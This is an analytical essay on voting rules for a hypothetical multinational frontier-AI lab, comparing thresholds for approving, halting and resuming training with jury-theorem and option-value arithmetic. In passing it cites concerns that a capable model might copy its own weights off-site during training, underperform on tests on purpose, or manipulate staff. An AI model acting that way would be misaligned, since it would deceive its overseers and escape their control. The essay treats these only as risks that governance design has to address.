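# Voting rules that make it easier to pause AI training than to deploy in a joint international AI lab

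## What a joint AI lab would vote on, and what has been proposed

A joint AI lab is one that several states own and govern together to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. No such lab exists. Private companies build today's frontier models, and when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, it made that decision alone. A joint lab would need a rule about who can start work and who can stop it. One option is to require broad consent before the lab trains a larger model or deploys one, but allow a small minority of members, or even a single member, to order a halt.

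The closest thing to an official plan for such a lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's launch text, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), announces a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion for its first phase. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year on publicly owned graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states set up a consortium, which becomes a shareholder in a non-profit European company, and the company hires the researchers and picks the projects. The organisers expect to start in the second quarter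 of 2027.

It is doubtful whether EFAI will be a joint lab in the sense above. Its founders want to go beyond large language models, towards models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation, and Libnanews reports no voting rule among the seven states and no right for any of them to stop a project. The trade press does treat EFAI as a joint lab, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a lab "to work on frontier AI models".

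Governments reached several other agreements on AI in 2026, none of which sets up a lab. In July, 29 countries founded an intergovernmental body for AI cooperation and governance, with China's backing (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international overseer (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States has since led one initiative on AI for science and researchers' access to computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026) and another on supply chain security (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Any account of how a joint lab might vote therefore has to rely on proposals by individual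 researchers.

### The stages of a model's life

Developers build a model in stages, and the points between stages are natural places for a vote.

In pre-training, the lab feeds a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. This can take months. In post-training, the developers make the model usable by tuning it for particular kinds of work, training it to refuse dangerous requests and making it cheaper to run. Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves, and in practice it happens alongside the other stages. Internal deployment is use inside the lab, for example to write the code and run the experiments for the next model. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through an online service that the lab can switch off or through publication of the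 weights, which is irreversible.

A step is an action that needs a vote before it starts, such as a larger training run or a deployment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives reasons to be cautious even before a model is released. Spies could steal the weights of a model that the lab uses only internally, or the lab's own developers could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model might copy its weights to outside machines before its training is complete. Good test results don't necessarily show that a model is safe, because some models can tell a test from real use and may underperform on purpose.

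Some of the evidence relevant to a step appears only after the lab has taken it, in the middle of a training run, when no vote is scheduled.

### Thresholds and defaults in a lab of nine states

Consider a hypothetical lab of nine states with one vote each, where the approval threshold, the number of votes needed to take a step, is six. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can defeat a proposal, is four, because only five votes remain if four members withhold theirs. In general, with *n* members and an approval threshold of *k*, the blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1. Three states could therefore block a proposal if the threshold were seven, and a single state could if the lab required unanimity.

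Requiring six of the nine votes makes a training run harder to start, but if the same requirement applies to halting, it also makes the run harder to stop. Suppose the nine approve a run by six votes to three. Seven weeks later, an interim evaluation reveals an unexpected capability, and two of the six change their minds. Five states now want to stop and four want to continue. The run would fall two votes short if it needed fresh approval, but it continues unless the states vote to halt it. If that also takes six votes, the five cannot stop it.

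The difference is in the default, meaning what happens if no vote reaches its threshold. The default is to do nothing before a step begins, but to continue once it is under way. So a lab that wants members with doubts to keep their power after work begins needs to give them a separate halt threshold, the number of votes needed to stop an activity already under way.

With a halt threshold of four, the groups that can stop a run are exactly those that could have blocked it, and the run continues only while six members are willing to let it. At three or fewer, a group of states that lost the original vote can stop the run immediately after it. "Easier to stop than to start" therefore covers two different rules. A halt threshold of five or four is lower than the approval threshold but gives doubters no more power than they had before the vote, while a threshold of three or fewer gives them more.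 At one, each member has a halt right, which is the power to order a halt without the others' consent.

A halt is the order to stop, and a pause is the period that follows until work resumes. The length of the pause depends on a third number, the resumption threshold, which is the number of votes needed to end it. When resuming requires a vote, inaction prolongs the pause. In a nine-member lab where one state can order a halt and six must vote to resume, a lone objector can begin a pause but needs three allies to block a vote to end it. If the pause instead lapses after, say, thirty days unless the members renew it, the objector has to find votes for renewal, and inaction lets the run resume. Two labs with the same approval and halt thresholds could therefore behave very differently.

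### A US-led lab with kill switches

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, designs a joint lab in some detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and does not plan to take this line of research further. He models the lab on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the idea behind the design, which is that other countries get meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project from day to day.

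Nine states would found the project: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them (the shares add up to 100% only if the 15% is a combined figure). Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which mainly means countries that do not train frontier models on their own. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy equity, but only countries could vote.

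Most decisions need a simple majority. Those MacAskill calls major need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). He counts deployment as a major decision, along with releasing model weights and choosing the values and behaviour to which the developers align the model.

To deploy a model, the US needs the support of five other founders and two-thirds of the vote. If the eight other founders hold equal shares, each has a little under 1.9%, so the US and five of them reach 61.4% and need another 5.3 points from other members. All nine founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point above the threshold. Non-founding countries can hold at most 33%, so even if they all vote no, they fall short of blocking deployment by the same margin.

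Blocking is much easier for the founders. The US can block any major decision alone, and any four other founders can block one together, even though four with average vote shares hold only 7.5% of the votes in total.

MacAskill does not list starting or halting a training run among the major decisions, so both would presumably need only a simple majority. With 52% of the vote, the US could then start a run and keep it going even if every other member opposed it.

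However, the proposal also includes kill switches. Half of the project's data-centre capacity would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. MacAskill wants them as a guard against American defection, such as a US seizure of the data centres once AGI exists, and does not present them as a way to settle a dispute over a worrying test result. But the switches would work whatever the reason for using them. If one leader can act alone, which is the natural reading though MacAskill never spells it out, any one of the nine founders could force a halt, even though the formal rules require a majority of votes.

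MacAskill gives no rule on when a leader may use the switch, how long the stop lasts or who can end it. The voting rules would let the US order a restart the same day, and another founder could then shut the machines down again. Another safeguard might fill part of this gap. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take six of the nine founders. If a shutdown returned the weights to their encrypted state, restarting would also require six founders, though MacAskill does not make this connection.

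In an appendix, he turns the plan into a draft treaty but leaves out the founding-member condition, the kill switches and the divided weights. Major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes, so four small founders can no longer block them. Without the US, a group that wants to stop a deployment needs more than a third of all votes, or roughly 70% of the votes the US does not hold.

Their position could be even weaker if the lab counts only votes from equity that someone holds. Before anyone buys any of the 23% on offer, the US would then have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself. MacAskill does give the US 52% of votes, so he may intend that share to be fixed. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the founding-member condition is the main restraint on the US, and the smaller founders would most need to see it in a treaty.

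Unlike the main proposal, the draft treaty requires AI development to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of written conditions for moving on to more capable models, which a supermajority of votes must approve. Members could write grounds for a halt into that policy, but the draft doesn't say who would decide whether those grounds exist in a given case. It lists enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision. If that covers a halt, stopping a training run would take two-thirds of the votes, while starting it would take just over half, which is the reverse of a rule that makes pausing easier.

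A halt under this plan would also restrict training outside the lab. Member states promise to train models above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic in a training run) only with the project's approval, so they could not continue such training at home. A model that used EFAI's entire public allotment for a year would stay under this limit. That allotment comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fair figure for an Nvidia H100.

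### A halt that any member of staff can start

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a project owned solely by the US government, so it has no member states to vote. Her design is based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, and much of it concerns how to stop.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would give the instruction through one designated colleague, a role that would rotate among senior staff. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might then have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official of the executive branch within several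 more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training. The President could also order a halt, but through the same designated colleague, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres physically cut off from outside networks. That would rule out the kind of remote switch a foreign leader might want under MacAskill's plan.

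She acknowledges that someone could use a safety concern as a pretext to sabotage the project, and she mentions a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. She argues for the stronger version because nobody can yet rule out a loss of control within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval after about an hour limits what a saboteur could achieve.

To move forward, the project would have to pass a series of checkpoints. At each one the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a particular setting, and the board would have to vote in favour by a supermajority. She suggests four:

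- before pre-training, once the plans for the run are final
- after pre-training and before post-training
- before internal deployment, where the board could allow some uses and refuse others
- before the model gets access to additional systems, data or computing power

The list does not include public release, an omission that suits a secret government project better than a lab that has to justify itself to several parliaments. She does not say how large the supermajority should be. She is more tentative about resuming training than about the checkpoints. She says the teams should present a safety case first, but only that the project "could consider" a supermajority vote to resume.

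If the project did adopt it, a pause would end within hours unless somebody senior extended it, but once the question reached the board, the pause would last unless a supermajority voted to end it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models far beyond today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Under her rule, a pause is justified if nobody can show that a model is safe, even if the board has not found it dangerous.

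Her procedure would need changes to work in a joint lab. Her proposed board consists of technical experts, whereas a joint lab's members are governments with their own interests. An engineer at the lab would also be a citizen of a member state, perhaps on loan from its ministry, so if staff had the right to call a halt, that state could use its engineer to call one.

| Decision | Forethought, main proposal | Forethought, draft treaty | Hastings-Woodhouse |
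|---|---|---|---|
| Start a larger training run | Simple majority, so the US alone | Simple majority, subject to a scaling policy | Supermajority of the board |
| Deploy inside the lab | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders, if "deployment" includes internal use | Two-thirds of votes, on the same condition | Supermajority of the board |
| Release | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Two-thirds of votes | No checkpoint suggested |
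| Halt training | Simple majority; kill switches for all founders' leaders | Simple majority, unless it counts as enforcement | Any technical staff member, or the President |
| Resume training | No special rule | No special rule | Board; supermajority as an option |

MacAskill sets out a detailed vote on deployment but writes almost nothing about how a halt would begin and end, while Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal includes a halt but no member states. A joint lab would need voting thresholds for both deployment and halts, and would have to decide whether stopping should be easier than starting, and by how much. In the nine-member example, six states must agree before a training run starts. With a halt threshold of four, the states that could have blocked the run can also end it, and with a threshold of one, any government can.

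## How the costs of two kinds of error set the thresholds

Suppose the members of a joint lab agree on how good a useful model would be and how bad a disaster would be, and disagree only about the facts, such as whether a planned training run is dangerous. Real governments also have conflicting interests, but in this simpler case the members can calculate how many votes a step should need from how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

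The lab suffers a loss *A* if it approves an unsafe step, and a loss *R*, the forgone benefits, if it refuses a safe one. A criminal jury can likewise err by convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out that which error is worse depends on the setting. Most people think it worse to convict the innocent, whereas a doctor may do more harm by leaving a sick patient untreated than by treating a healthy one. The usual case for requiring broad consent before a step in AI rests on the belief that *A* is far larger than *R*.

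### From two losses to a number of votes

Let *n* be the number of members, and suppose each judges correctly with probability *p*, which is above one half and is the same for safe and unsafe steps. Suppose also that members vote as they judge and that their mistakes are independent. Let *s* be the probability, before anyone votes, that the step is safe. For the nine-member lab, take the invented figures *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.9.

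Before the vote, the odds are 9 to 1 that the step is safe. Each member votes yes on 70% of safe steps and 30% of unsafe ones, so each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each no vote divides them by the same number. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the margin matters. A vote of six to three has a margin of three, which raises the odds to 9 × 2.33³, or about 114 to 1.

Going ahead has an expected loss of *A* times the probability that the step is unsafe. Refusing has an expected loss of *R* times the probability that it is safe. The lab should therefore approve when the odds of safety are at least *A*/*R*. With *y* yes votes the margin is 2*y* − *n*, and taking logarithms gives the condition for approval:

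*y* ≥ *n*/2 + [ln(*A*/*R*) + ln((1 − *s*)/*s*)] / (2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove a more general version for members of unequal ability.

If *A* is 100 times *R*, the right-hand side is 5.92, so the lab needs six yes votes. At a ratio of 1,000 the value is 7.28, so the lab needs eight, and at 10,000 the value is 8.64, so it needs all nine. The table shows the range of ratios for which each threshold is best and how often the lab would make each mistake.

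| Yes votes needed, of nine | Best when *A*/*R* is about | Chance of refusing a safe step | Chance of approving an unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 21 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 21 to 114 | 27% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 114 to 622 | 54% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 622 to 3,389 | 80% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 3,389 to 18,452 | 96% | 0.002% |

Requiring unanimity would be close to a ban, since it would stop 96% of safe steps. If wrongly going ahead is more than about 18,450 times as harmful as wrongly stopping, even nine yes votes out of nine leave too much doubt to justify going ahead.

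When the ratio is 100, setting the threshold one vote too high does little harm. The average loss per proposal is 0.50*R* with a threshold of six and 0.53*R* with a threshold of seven. With a threshold of five it is 1.08*R*, more than the 0.90*R* the lab would lose by refusing every proposal.

The accuracy of members' judgement affects the threshold about as much as the losses do. If members are right 90% of the time, a ratio of 10,000 requires seven votes instead of nine. If they are right 60% of the time, a ratio of 100 requires eight votes, and at 1,000 no number of votes is enough.

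The threshold also depends on which mistakes members tend to make. Suppose cautious members say yes to only 60% of safe steps but no to 90% of unsafe ones. Four yes votes are then enough at a ratio of 100, by Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's general formula. If members instead say yes to 90% of safe steps and no to only 60% of unsafe ones, eight are needed. A high threshold is therefore harder to justify in a lab whose members object readily, because a yes from such a member is strong evidence that a step is safe.

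Ideally, more accurate members should have more voting weight. By the same formula, a state whose evaluators are right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one whose evaluators are right 70% of the time. MacAskill's plan allocates votes by equity, which may have little to do with evaluators' accuracy. But a treaty has to fix the votes before anyone knows how accurate each state's evaluators will be, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich accept that equal votes are a plausible choice when the voting rule is set before the members are chosen.

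### When a simple majority is best

If the two errors are equally bad and the step is as likely to be safe as unsafe, both logarithms in the numerator are zero, and five votes of nine are enough. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that simple majority is then the best of the rules that give every member an equal vote, if members are as good at recognising safe steps as unsafe ones.

The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic reason to trust such a majority. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time.

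There is also an argument from fairness, which Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, take from a theorem that May proved in 1952. Simple majority is the only rule that meets five conditions together:

- it gives a result for every combination of votes
- it treats all voters alike
- it treats both options alike
- it never moves against a change in the votes
- it lets one changed vote break a tie

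Someone who favours simple majority for the joint lab can still believe that a disaster would be much worse than a delay. If 90% of proposed steps are safe (*s* = 0.9), five votes is the right threshold for any cost ratio between about 4 and 21. If 99% are safe, five votes are enough even at a ratio of 100. The disagreement is then about how often the lab will propose something dangerous, and past proposals might eventually provide some evidence about that.

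A lab that wants a higher threshold usually writes it as a share, such as two-thirds. List argues that this is a mistake if the purpose is to get the facts right, because the strength of the evidence depends on the margin, the difference in votes between the two sides. In his example, a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 for conviction gives stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous jury of 12, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

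Suppose the joint lab grows from nine members to 27. At a ratio of 100, it still needs a margin of three votes, which is now 15 to 12, or 56%. A treaty that fixed the threshold at two-thirds would require 18 votes to 9. In the original lab, that margin of nine would have meant a unanimous vote. List also shows that if each member is right less often than the required share (for example, 60% of the time under a two-thirds rule), the chance of approving a safe step falls towards zero as the group grows. He accepts that a fixed share may still make sense for other reasons, such as protecting minorities or giving a decision legitimacy.

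### One threshold seen from two sides

Suppose the run has begun and the members vote on whether to continue. If continuing an unsafe run costs *A*, and permanently stopping a safe one costs *R*, they face the same calculation as before. At a ratio of 100, the run should continue only if at least six of the nine members judge it safe, which is the same as stopping it if four judge it unsafe. Goodin and List prove a general version of this for rules that leave only an equal split undecided. Under such rules, if a small group can block one option, only a correspondingly large group can block the other.

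A halt threshold below four therefore needs a further reason. When eight members judge a run safe and one does not, the odds are 3,389 to 1 that it is safe. If continuing an unsafe run is 100 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the expected loss from stopping this run permanently is about 34 times the expected harm prevented.

Goodin and List's defence of special majorities (their term for thresholds above a simple majority) leads to the same demand for a further reason. They think such a threshold makes sense where a minority deserves protection, or where "more likely than not" is too weak a standard of proof. In their view, anyone who wants a rule that also favours one option when the votes fall short must justify that separately, as the presumption of innocence does in criminal trials. Unequal losses can justify a six-vote approval threshold. But the same losses already justify letting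 four members stop a run, so someone who wants to give that power to one member needs another reason.

Where neither option deserves to be the default, Goodin and List suggest requiring the same large majority for both and settling the cases in between some other way. They describe a mild drug that the state licenses if it is 90% certain that the drug works and bans if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops may sell it without official approval. A joint lab could treat a deployed model similarly, allowing existing uses but no new ones while neither side has six votes. A middle option is harder to find for a training run, because the computers keep running while the members are undecided.

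The match between requiring six votes to start a run and four to stop it also depends on everyone voting. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) explains that when a rule requires a fraction of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Suppose five members support a run, three oppose it and one abstains. A vote to start the run fails because it needs six, but a vote to halt it also fails because it needs four, so a run already under way continues. The lab could keep the two thresholds aligned by requiring six votes to continue a run, so that an abstention counts against the run in both cases.

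### Why a short halt can justify a lower threshold

A short halt may cost far less than a refusal. If it costs a hundredth of *R*, the ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, and the run should continue only if all nine members judge it safe.

Suppose that refusing a run sets the lab back by a year and that the harm from delay grows in proportion to its length. Each 1% of *R* then corresponds to a little under four days of delay. One dissenter is enough for any halt below about 3% of *R*, or about ten days. A month-long halt would come to about 8% of *R*, so two members would have to ask for it.

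This argument assumes that the halt prevents the disaster. If the lab stops for four days, learns nothing and restarts, it has only postponed the danger, so the value of waiting depends on what the lab can find out. If the halt would reveal a real danger with probability *d*, the relevant ratio is *d* times *A*, divided by the cost of the halt. In the example, one dissenter is enough only if *d* is above about a third.

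The total loss from short halts isn't always small either, because letting any one member trigger them would produce many false alarms. With *p* = 0.7, at least one of the nine would object to 96% of safe runs. If *A* is 1,000 times *R*, the same arithmetic justifies a four-day pause even when nobody objects, provided that the pause would reveal the danger. That is an argument for scheduled checks, like the checkpoints Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, whether or not any member has the right to call a halt.

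New information can also lower the right halt threshold. Suppose an interim test result reduces everyone's estimate that the run is safe from 90% to 50%. At a ratio of 100, eight members must then judge the run safe for it to continue, so two can stop it even if the stop is permanent. (This assumes their votes reflect more than the test result, which would otherwise count twice.)

Late in a run, however, the costs may justify a higher threshold for stopping permanently. The lab has already used most of the computing power, so stopping for good saves little and gives up a nearly finished model. If this makes stopping five times as costly as refusing the run at the start, the ratio drops from 100 to 20, and stopping the run should require five members. The argument for making halts easier therefore applies mainly to temporary ones.

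### When members rely on the same evidence

The calculation so far treats nine votes as nine separate pieces of evidence, but the members of a joint lab would probably read the same safety case and test results. If a test missed a dangerous capability, it would mislead all of them.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one. If a conviction requires a high level of certainty, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to reach that level.

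Suppose the lab's shared evidence points the wrong way 5% of the time, and each member reads it correctly with probability 0.7. Six yes votes now bring the odds of safety to only 69 to 1, so a ratio of 100 requires seven. Nine yes votes bring them to about 169 to 1, compared with 18,452 to 1 when the members' errors were independent. At a ratio of 1,000, no number of yes votes would be enough, and the lab would have to look for better evidence, for example by giving several members' evaluators separate access to the model to run their own tests.

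Members could also be worse than chance, for example if a dangerous model looks safe because it underperforms on purpose. Goodin and Estlund note in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that if voters are right less than half the time, a majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Under the standard assumptions, a 60–40 split suggests that average competence is either 0.6 or 0.4, and the vote alone doesn't show which. *Jury theorems*, a survey of this literature, concludes that the claim that very large groups are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications. These points don't justify simple majority when *A* is much larger than *R*, but they do make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

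### Voting against one's own judgement

Members might also vote against their own judgment, even if they share the same aims. A vote changes the outcome only when the others are exactly one vote short of the threshold, so a rational member considers what would be true in that case when deciding how to vote.

Suppose the nine-member lab requires unanimity although the ratio is only 100. One member thinks a run is unsafe. Her vote matters only if the other eight have all voted yes, and if they voted honestly, the odds of safety are 3,389 to 1 even after she counts her own doubts. Those odds are well above 100 to 1, so she should vote yes. But the other members can reason the same way, and if they do, a yes vote no longer shows that the voter thinks the run is safe.

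Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, built a model of juries on this reasoning. They found that unanimity can make both kinds of error likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury. In the nine-member lab, the same reasoning leads to a stable pattern in which members with doubts vote yes about a third of the time. The lab would then approve 0.34% of unsafe steps, which is still a low rate but about 170 times the rate under unanimity if everyone voted honestly. It would still refuse 87% of safe steps.

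With a threshold of six, members should vote honestly. A doubter's vote decides the outcome when five others vote yes and three vote no. Counting her own doubts, the odds that the run is safe are then 21 to 1, below the required 100 to 1, so she should vote no. For a member who thinks the run is safe, the odds are 114 to 1, so she should vote yes. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that under an equal-vote threshold rule, honest voting is rational only if the threshold is the best available for the losses involved. If members differ in ability, honest voting may not be rational even with the best threshold, because the least able members can sometimes help the group by ignoring their own judgement.

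The same reasoning applies to a halt right. A member considering a halt should ask why none of the other eight has called one. If they have all looked at the evidence, their silence suggests that the run is safe. With *A* at 100 times *R*, a lone doubter should still call a halt that costs a hundredth of *R*, but not one that costs a tenth. A conscientious member might therefore not use the right when a halt is expensive, even if they have real doubts.

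It is unclear how much of this would carry over to governments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people voted under majority or unanimity rules, some after a discussion. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions departed from the theory.

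Members of a joint lab would talk before they voted, and could bring back a proposal that failed. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model and identifies conditions under which honest voting is rational and unanimity does better than any other rule. Other research on deliberation is less favourable. *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016) uses simulations and advises against requiring more than a simple majority. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. A joint lab probably shouldn't adopt unanimity just because it looks like the safest rule.

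### Nobody knows the ratio of losses

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows *A*/*R*. Because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm, multiplying the ratio by ten adds only about 1.4 votes to the threshold in the nine-member lab. But people who think seriously about AI differ by much more than a factor of ten. Someone who expects accidents on the scale of an industrial disaster might put the ratio at 20, which calls for a simple majority. Someone who thinks the lab could cause human extinction might put it above 20,000, and would then find the step unacceptable even after a unanimous vote. *R* is uncertain too, since it includes whatever a safe model would have contributed to medicine or science.

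The case for an easy temporary halt depends less on the exact ratio of *A* to *R*. If a halt costs a hundredth of *R* and would reveal a real danger, a single dissenter should be enough to trigger it whenever *A* is more than about 34 times *R*. Members who put the ratio at 50 would disagree with those who put it at 5,000 about how many votes a new training run should need, but both could agree that one member's objection justifies a four-day halt. The lab can also partly control the cost of a halt by limiting its length in the rules.

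## What irreversibility adds to the case for an easy halt

A joint lab can usually restart a training run after stopping it, but it cannot take back model weights after publishing them. When acting is permanent and waiting is not, waiting can be better even if acting immediately looks worthwhile.

In the 1970s, economists worked out how irreversibility affects decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the permanent development of a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who waits can still build the road if the forest turns out to be worth little, but if she builds first, she cannot restore the forest after learning that people valued it highly. A planner who only compares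 average costs and benefits today misses this difference and will build too often.

Option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics, is the value of what a decision-maker can learn by delaying a permanent step. The OECD explains that it arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

### When waiting beats a good bet

Suppose a step gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 0.5%. The expected value of acting now is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or 4.95, so a lab that had to decide once and for all should go ahead.

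Now suppose the lab can wait for a test that is certain to reveal any danger, and that waiting lowers the expected value by 1. The lab will then take the step only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 9.95 − 1, or 8.95. If the test catches only half of the unsafe cases, the remaining risk lowers that value by another 2.5, to 6.45. That is still better than acting now, but if waiting lowers the value by 6 instead of 1, even a perfect test isn't worth the delay.

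| Choice | Value if waiting costs 1 | Value if waiting costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 8.95 | 3.95 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of the unsafe cases | 6.45 | 1.45 |

In this example, a perfect test is worth waiting for if the loss from delay is less than 5, and the weaker test is worth waiting for if the loss is less than 2.5. False alarms lower these thresholds. If the loss from delay is 1, the weaker test is not worth waiting for if it would make the lab give up more than about 15% of safe steps.

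The result depends on the loss being permanent. If the lab could reverse the step at the first sign of harm and lose only 20, acting now would be worth 9.85, more than waiting for a perfect test.

Permanent harm already increases the loss from an unsafe step in the error-cost formula, so a further penalty for irreversibility would count it twice. Option value is a separate reason to wait, and it depends on what the lab can learn in the meantime.

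Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some of what a joint lab needs to know, such as better methods of testing models, does arrive whether or not the lab trains anything, but before a training run starts there is no new model to test. Halfway through, staff can save a copy of the partly trained model and examine it while the run is paused. Option value is therefore often a better argument for interrupting a run than for refusing to start one.

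The original result is also most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. Later economists found that it can fail when the choice is how much to invest. The lab would often face that kind of choice with a training run, because it could choose a smaller one.

### Why a group can lose from the option to wait

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) uses a model of two votes to show that a group that decides by voting can be worse off for having the option to wait. This cannot happen to a single decision-maker, because she can ignore the option.

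In their model, a project costs every voter an amount *c* in each of two periods, and gives those who benefit in a period 1 in that period. In their main case, each voter has an even chance of benefiting in each period, but at the first vote she knows only whether she would benefit in the first. If the project passes at that vote, it is permanent. Otherwise the voters learn whether they would benefit in the second period and vote again, with the same threshold.

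If the group voted only once, simple majority would be the best rule on average, assuming that every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When voters have the option to wait, the best threshold rises to between 63.6% and two-thirds, apart from rounding, and simple majority becomes the worst rule, worse even than unanimity. For nine voters, Messner and Polborn's result gives a best threshold of six votes.

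A higher threshold doesn't always make voters more cautious, though. Take nine voters and a project with a cost of 0.15. A voter who would lose from it in the first period still expects to gain 0.20 over both periods if it passes now. By Messner and Polborn's formula, waiting is worth 0.24 to her if five votes can adopt the project later, so she votes no. If adoption takes six votes, the project is less likely to pass later and waiting is worth only 0.14, so she votes yes. Those who benefit immediately vote yes as well, so the higher threshold leads to unanimous approval at the first vote.

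The effect reverses when the project is bad. At a cost of 0.77, even a voter who benefits in the first period expects to lose 0.04 overall. With a threshold of five, she still votes yes because she expects to lose more, 0.07, by waiting. The others might adopt the project at the second vote, when she could be among the losers, having missed the early gain. With a threshold of six, this risk is smaller, so she votes no.

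Behaviour like this can make the option to wait harmful. Messner and Polborn find that a group of more than five voters does worse on average with the option to wait, even under the best threshold, than with one final vote by simple majority. The problem disappears if the group can use a low threshold for the first vote and a higher one for the second. They doubt this is usually practical, because someone could present an old project as a new one.

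For a joint lab, these results matter most when members disagree about who will gain from a model, for example because its release would help some countries' industries and hurt others'. Messner and Polborn's voters are uncertain about their own payoffs and face no shared danger. If the lab's members mainly fear a disaster that would hit everyone, they are closer to the single decision-maker in the worked example, for whom having the option to wait does no harm.

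Messner and Polborn also study a version in which voters may be able to repeal the project at the second vote. Even then, the best threshold in their model stays above 63.6% and can come close to three-quarters. When a simple majority can start and stop a project freely, people vote according to how it affects them today. If a decision is hard to reverse, they have to consider its effects in both periods, and the group becomes better at choosing projects whose gains exceed their losses. A low halt threshold might make the group worse at this. However, the model uses the same threshold for starting and repealing a project, so it doesn't compare an easy repeal with a difficult one.

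A model by Strulovici gives another reason for caution about easy halts. In it, voters can stop a risky project at any time, but they learn about it only while it continues. The group always stops too early to maximize its members' total benefit. This result could apply to a lab that learns mainly by letting people use its models.

### When members expect others to give in

A permanent step can also pass because members expect it to pass eventually. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) study a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. Leaving is permanent, while a vote to remain allows another vote in the next period. Publishing a model's weights has the same structure, since the lab can revisit a decision not to publish but cannot undo publication.

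In their model, a voter receives ½ in each period that the group remains. Once it has left, she receives either 1 or 0 in each period, depending on conditions in that period. Suppose that leaving brings 0.4 per period on average, and that voters give each period 90% of the weight of the one before. A voter who would gain from leaving today gets a weighted total of 4.6 if the group leaves now and 5 if it never leaves, so she would prefer never to leave. But if she expects the others to leave at the next vote, remaining today brings her a total of only 4.1, so she votes to leave now.

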